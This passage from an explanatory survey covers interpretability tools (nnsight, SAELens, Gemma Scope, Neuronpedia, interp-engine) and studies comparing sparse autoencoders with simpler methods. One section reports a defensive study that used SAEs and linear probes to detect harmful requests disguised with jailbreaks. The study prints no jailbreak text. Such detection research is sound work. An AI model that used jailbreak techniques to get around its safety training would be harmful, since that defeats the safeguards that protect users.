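Anthropic built Garcon to give its own staff this kind of remote access, which suggests that it is technically feasible. Companies may still have reasons to refuse. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues themselves warn that access to a model's internals could help people find and exploit its weaknesses, and companies might also worry that activations would help competitors copy the model. NDIF's pages still describe ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services that let users see only inputs and outputs.

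### Common names and faster engines

nnsight keeps each model's original part names. The first layer is `model.transformer.h[0]` in GPT-2 but `model.model.layers[0]` in Llama, so code for one model fails on the other until the user changes the names. TransformerLens had solved this problem by rewriting the models. nnterp, a library by Clément Dumas that works on top of nnsight, gives matching parts the same names without a rewrite.

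Neuronpedia, the website for browsing sparse autoencoders, adopted nnsight for several of its models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, according to Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. They also credit nnterp with making it easier to access the same points inside different models.

Speed became a larger concern as sites like Neuronpedia offered bigger models to more people. Companies that serve models to the public use programs called inference servers, such as vLLM and SGLang, which get far more work out of each GPU than ordinary research code. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains why hooks are hard to use with them:

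- The server joins tokens from many unrelated texts into one long array, so a hook cannot tell which text an activation belongs to.
- It cuts long texts into pieces and processes them at different times.
- It splits each layer across several GPUs, so a hook on one GPU may see only part of a value.
- It often replays a pre-recorded sequence of GPU instructions, which makes it difficult for a hook to decide during the run what to save.

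Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified SGLang to get around these problems. It needed activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Collecting these activations at 100 tokens per second would have taken nearly a year.

Goodfire's engineers recorded the residual stream only at points where the GPUs had already combined their partial results. They needed the model only to read existing text, so they left out the pre-recorded instructions, which matter mainly when a model is generating text. The modified server copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, and separate threads saved it to disk and matched it to the right text. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten of these machines could finish the job in about six hours and produce about 33 terabytes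 of compressed data. Goodfire then trained the sparse autoencoder and used its latents to change the model's reasoning while the model was running.

Goodfire built this system for its own research. Neuronpedia released a public tool with similar aims, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes it as a version of vLLM that can read and change activations at 34 standard hook points, which have the same names in every supported model. It now runs all of Neuronpedia's public tools, only seven months after the site announced its move to nnsight. Lin's team compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other interpretability software and found errors in some of the other programs.

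On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model, Lin reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput (total text processed per second) of Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models. In a demonstration that timed a single response from the same model, interp-engine was about 7 times faster, which is closer to the speedup a single user would notice. Neither figure is a comparison with nnsight, which can also run models through vLLM. nnsight is still more flexible because it can access individual operations inside a layer as well as the layer's standard inputs and outputs.

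Users of interp-engine have to supply their own GPUs, which remain scarce for academic researchers. The ten machines in Goodfire's six-hour estimate have 80 GPUs in total, while NDIF has 32 for all its users, 24 of them older A40s.

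## Training, sharing and browsing sparse autoencoders with SAELens, Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

Goodfire had to modify an inference server to train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a trillion-parameter model. Most researchers use a library such as SAELens to train SAEs on far smaller models, or download pretrained ones, such as those in Gemma Scope. They can browse the latents on Neuronpedia without writing code.

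### SAELens

SAELens grew out of code that Joseph Bloom wrote at MATS, a research mentoring programme, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. In February 2024 Bloom released 12 SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each had about 25,000 latents, with 12 to 71 active on an average token, depending on the layer. To test how much information the SAEs lost, Bloom replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured GPT-2's prediction loss. It rose from about 3.3 to 3.57 in the worst case, so the model assigned roughly a quarter less probability to the correct next token on average.

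Training one of these SAEs took about three hours on 300 million tokens. An earlier, larger one had taken 20 hours and cost around $10. Bloom at first credited much of the improvement to ghost gradients, a trick from Anthropic for reviving "dead" latents that never become active. Within a day, a reader found an error in Bloom's implementation that had kept the trick from working as intended. Some of the improvement had come from using fewer latents. The SAEs were still good, but SAELens later dropped ghost gradients.

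By July 2024, David Chanin was maintaining SAELens with Bloom. Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (*SAELens*, 2024) also list Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong as maintainers. The library now belongs to Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, and Chanin and colleagues name Chanin as its active developer.

To train an SAE, the user chooses a model, a hook point, a dataset and a type of SAE. SAELens runs the text through the model, collects the activations in a buffer and trains the SAE on them in batches. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a single A100 GPU can usually train a decent SAE within hours.

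By default, SAELens runs the model throughout training to generate activations. A user who plans to try many settings can instead store the activations on disk and reuse them, but for one layer of GPT-2 small, 300 million tokens take up about 0.9 terabytes, at 768 numbers per token and 4 bytes per number. Sparsify, a library from the research group EleutherAI, always recomputes the activations. This needs no storage, so it suits very large models and datasets, but the model has to run again for every new setting. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* contrasts this approach with SAELens, although SAELens stores activations only if the user chooses to.

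Most users never train an SAE and instead load a published one from Hugging Face with a single command. Anyone who trains one with SAELens can upload it for others. SAELens can then insert the SAE into a running model, where the user can read and change latents like any other activation. For example, a user can switch off latent 1,000 by writing a hook that sets it to zero, so that the SAE reconstructs the activation without it.

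That would normally change more than one latent, because the SAE's reconstruction *x̂* is never exactly equal to the activation *x*. SAELens therefore has an option to save the error, *x* − *x̂*, and add it back after the intervention. If the latent had strength *f*<sub>i</sub> and direction *d*<sub>i</sub>, the result is:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* − *f*<sub>i</sub> *d*<sub>i</sub>

The rest of the activation stays the same. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that TransformerLens's weight conversion can spoil the results, because most SAEs were trained on activations from the unconverted model. SAEs also work with nnsight or ordinary PyTorch hooks.

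Version 6 of SAELens separated the training code from language models, so researchers can train SAEs on image models too. It also gave each type of SAE its own settings and removed many old options, which its developers had found confusing for newcomers.

### Gemma Scope

Bloom's SAEs covered one small model from 2019. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which covers the much more capable Gemma 2 family.

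Its SAEs differ from the early ones in how they decide which latents are active. The early penalty on the sum of the strengths removes weak latents but also pushes down the strengths of the ones that belong there. Gemma Scope uses a function called JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(*z*) = *z* if *z* > θ, and 0 otherwise

If three latents each have a threshold of 2, encoder outputs of 0.4, 1.7 and 5 become 0, 0 and 5, so the strong latent keeps its full strength. The penalty now counts active latents, so a strong latent adds no more to it than a weak one. The thresholds also have to be learned during training, but a tiny change in a threshold usually switches no latent on or off, and so gives no gradient to follow. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used an approximate gradient.

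Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, and the residual stream at three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The smallest SAEs have about 16,000 latents and the largest about a million. In total, the SAEs have more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap.

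Few other organisations could have made this collection. Most of the SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens. An activation in Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers, so storing one site (one of the three places in one layer) takes:

8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes, or about 104 tebibytes

Gemma Scope stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 2,000 times what all 12 of Bloom's training runs would have needed. It also used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations so they could train several SAEs at each site. They estimate that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating it again.

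More latents don't always make an SAE more useful. A larger SAE reconstructs activations more accurately, but some of its extra latents just split one latent from a smaller SAE into more specialised ones. Lieberum and colleagues released matching SAEs of several sizes so that others could study this, and noted that researchers had not agreed on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably.

### Neuronpedia

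Neuronpedia started in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It soon became a game in which players wrote explanations of what neurons respond to. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, at Bloom's suggestion, Lin closed it and turned the site into a service for SAE researchers, with an API for fetching data and steering models.

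Each latent has a page called a dashboard. Anthropic designed the original dashboards for its own SAEs, and Callum McDougall reproduced them in an open-source library, sae-vis, which Neuronpedia adopted. One latent in the newer Gemma Scope 2 collection, for example, represents online scams. A visitor to a page like this sees:

- a short explanation, usually from a language model;
- the texts on which the latent was most active, with stronger shading on tokens where it was stronger, such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam";
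- the tokens that the latent's direction makes more or less likely as the model's next word. A GPT-2 latent that Bloom labelled "President" promotes the first names of presidents;
- a box for testing the latent on new text.

The box matters because the top examples can mislead. A latent may respond most strongly to scams but respond to something quite different at lower strengths. For some models, the visitor can also steer the output by raising or lowering the latent's strength as the model generates text.

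Neuronpedia relies on language models to explain latents because there are millions of them, too many for volunteers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe how the method came to need less compute. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write an explanation from the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, then predict the neuron's activation at every token from the explanation alone. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, and making all those predictions took a lot of compute. In 2024 Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that needed less, including "fuzzing", in which a model is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. Heap and colleagues could use Llama 3.1 70B both to write the explanations and to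 score them.

On 31 March 2025 Lin published Neuronpedia's code and over 4 terabytes of its data, which covered 11 models and included more than 50 million explanations. Anyone can now run a private copy of the site with their own SAEs. The site's funders include the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF, which all support AI safety work.

A latent's dashboard doesn't show which earlier latents activated it or which later ones it affects. Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace these connections in its own models. In May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that generates the graphs for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia displays them in the browser.

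The method replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. Each active latent becomes a point in the graph, and each connection shows how much one latent contributes to another or to the final answer. The library then removes the connections that matter least. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph might show a path from "Dallas" through a latent for Texas to the answer "Austin". At first, circuit-tracer supported only a few models. Since version 0.3.1, it can use nnsight to work with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, once the user has written a short list matching the names of the model's parts.

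### Steering against simple baselines

Researchers now had millions of labelled latents, but little evidence that these were better than simpler tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested Gemma Scope on two practical tasks: steering a model towards a concept and detecting the concept in text. It took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

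For steering, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method cannot get a high score by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

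Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, one of the simplest ways to find a direction, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and SAEs were again uncompetitive.

Unlike the SAEs, the simple methods were trained on labelled examples. Training without labels is an advantage when nobody knows which concepts to look for, but when the concept is known, labels are cheap. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 144 examples for each concept, which cost less than one cent per concept.

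Defenders of SAEs replied that AxBench had often steered with the wrong latents. Neuronpedia's explanations describe the text that activates a latent, but steering depends on what the latent does to the output. A latent that detects "Eiffel" might mainly make the model output "Tower", so it would be a poor choice for steering the model toward Paris. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing latents by their effect on the output closes most of the gap, and that the text that activates a latent is a poor guide to how well it steers.

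Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found better labels with data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. If a latent was active mostly on posts tagged "baseball", and on most of those posts, they gave it that label. They then discarded latents with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still not as well as a prompt. They consider the comparison with prompts somewhat unfair, since Gemma's developers had trained it to follow instructions.

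Both replies make a good case that AxBench underrated the latents. But keeping the 50 best matches favours concepts for which the SAE has a good latent. A user usually starts with a concept and needs a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, so it loses much of the SAE's advantage over difference-in-means.

### Google DeepMind's own test

The team that built Gemma Scope also tested whether SAEs were useful in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks because a detector that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data than a linear probe, which uses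 the whole activation.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with two new kinds. Some prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

| Detector | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the activation | Nearly perfect, including on the new prompts |
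| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training data |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good on familiar prompts, clearly worse on new ones |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new prompts |

The last result suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suspected that the cause was Gemma Scope's training data, which contained no real chatbot conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

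The SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and the team corrected this before the main comparison. That correction may have helped the linear probes too, so the comparison may slightly understate the value of SAEs. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws in datasets about as well.

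Smith and colleagues acknowledged that one disappointing task was not enough reason to change direction. But other work, including AxBench, had found similar results, and the few clear successes involved rather artificial tasks. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring strange, unexplained behaviour, where researchers have no labelled examples to train a probe on.

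### What explanation scores measure

An explanation on Neuronpedia can be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each SAE with the fuzzing test. If explanation scores measured learned concepts, latents from the random models should score much lower, because those models have learned nothing about language.

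In the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones, but the difference was clearer in the smallest. As a check, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise instead of consistent vectors for each token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Much of this is because latents in the random models were mostly active on one token or a few. An explanation such as "active on the word 'bank'" is easy to write and verify, and even a random network carries information about which word it received. Latents in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but abstraction does not raise the fuzzing score. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but recommend reporting results from a random model alongside them and measuring how abstract the latents are.

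### Gemma Scope 2 and after

In December 2025, nine months after lowering the priority of SAE research, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger collection than the first. It covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. It includes transcoders for every layer, which circuit-tracer needs, and crosscoders, which learn one set of latents for several layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much as the first collection.

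Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team still hoped the collection would be useful to others. The first Gemma Scope had already supported research on why models hallucinate and on how to find information that models have learned not to reveal. Few outside groups could afford to make a replacement, so the release could be worthwhile even if the team had turned to other work.

The new collection also addresses some of the problems from March. Every base-model SAE has a version trained further for the chat model. The team also used Matryoshka training, which trains smaller groups of the SAE's latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. This reduces feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. Smith and colleagues had named this method as one of the few encouraging developments.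 These changes may make the latents more reliable, but the announcement includes no new comparison with linear probes or prompts.

Neuronpedia had dashboards for more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 latents by January 2026, but many of its later additions don't use SAEs. In May, its *The Residual Stream* introduced natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method that turns activations into written descriptions. In June, Neuronpedia added HeadVis displays for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.
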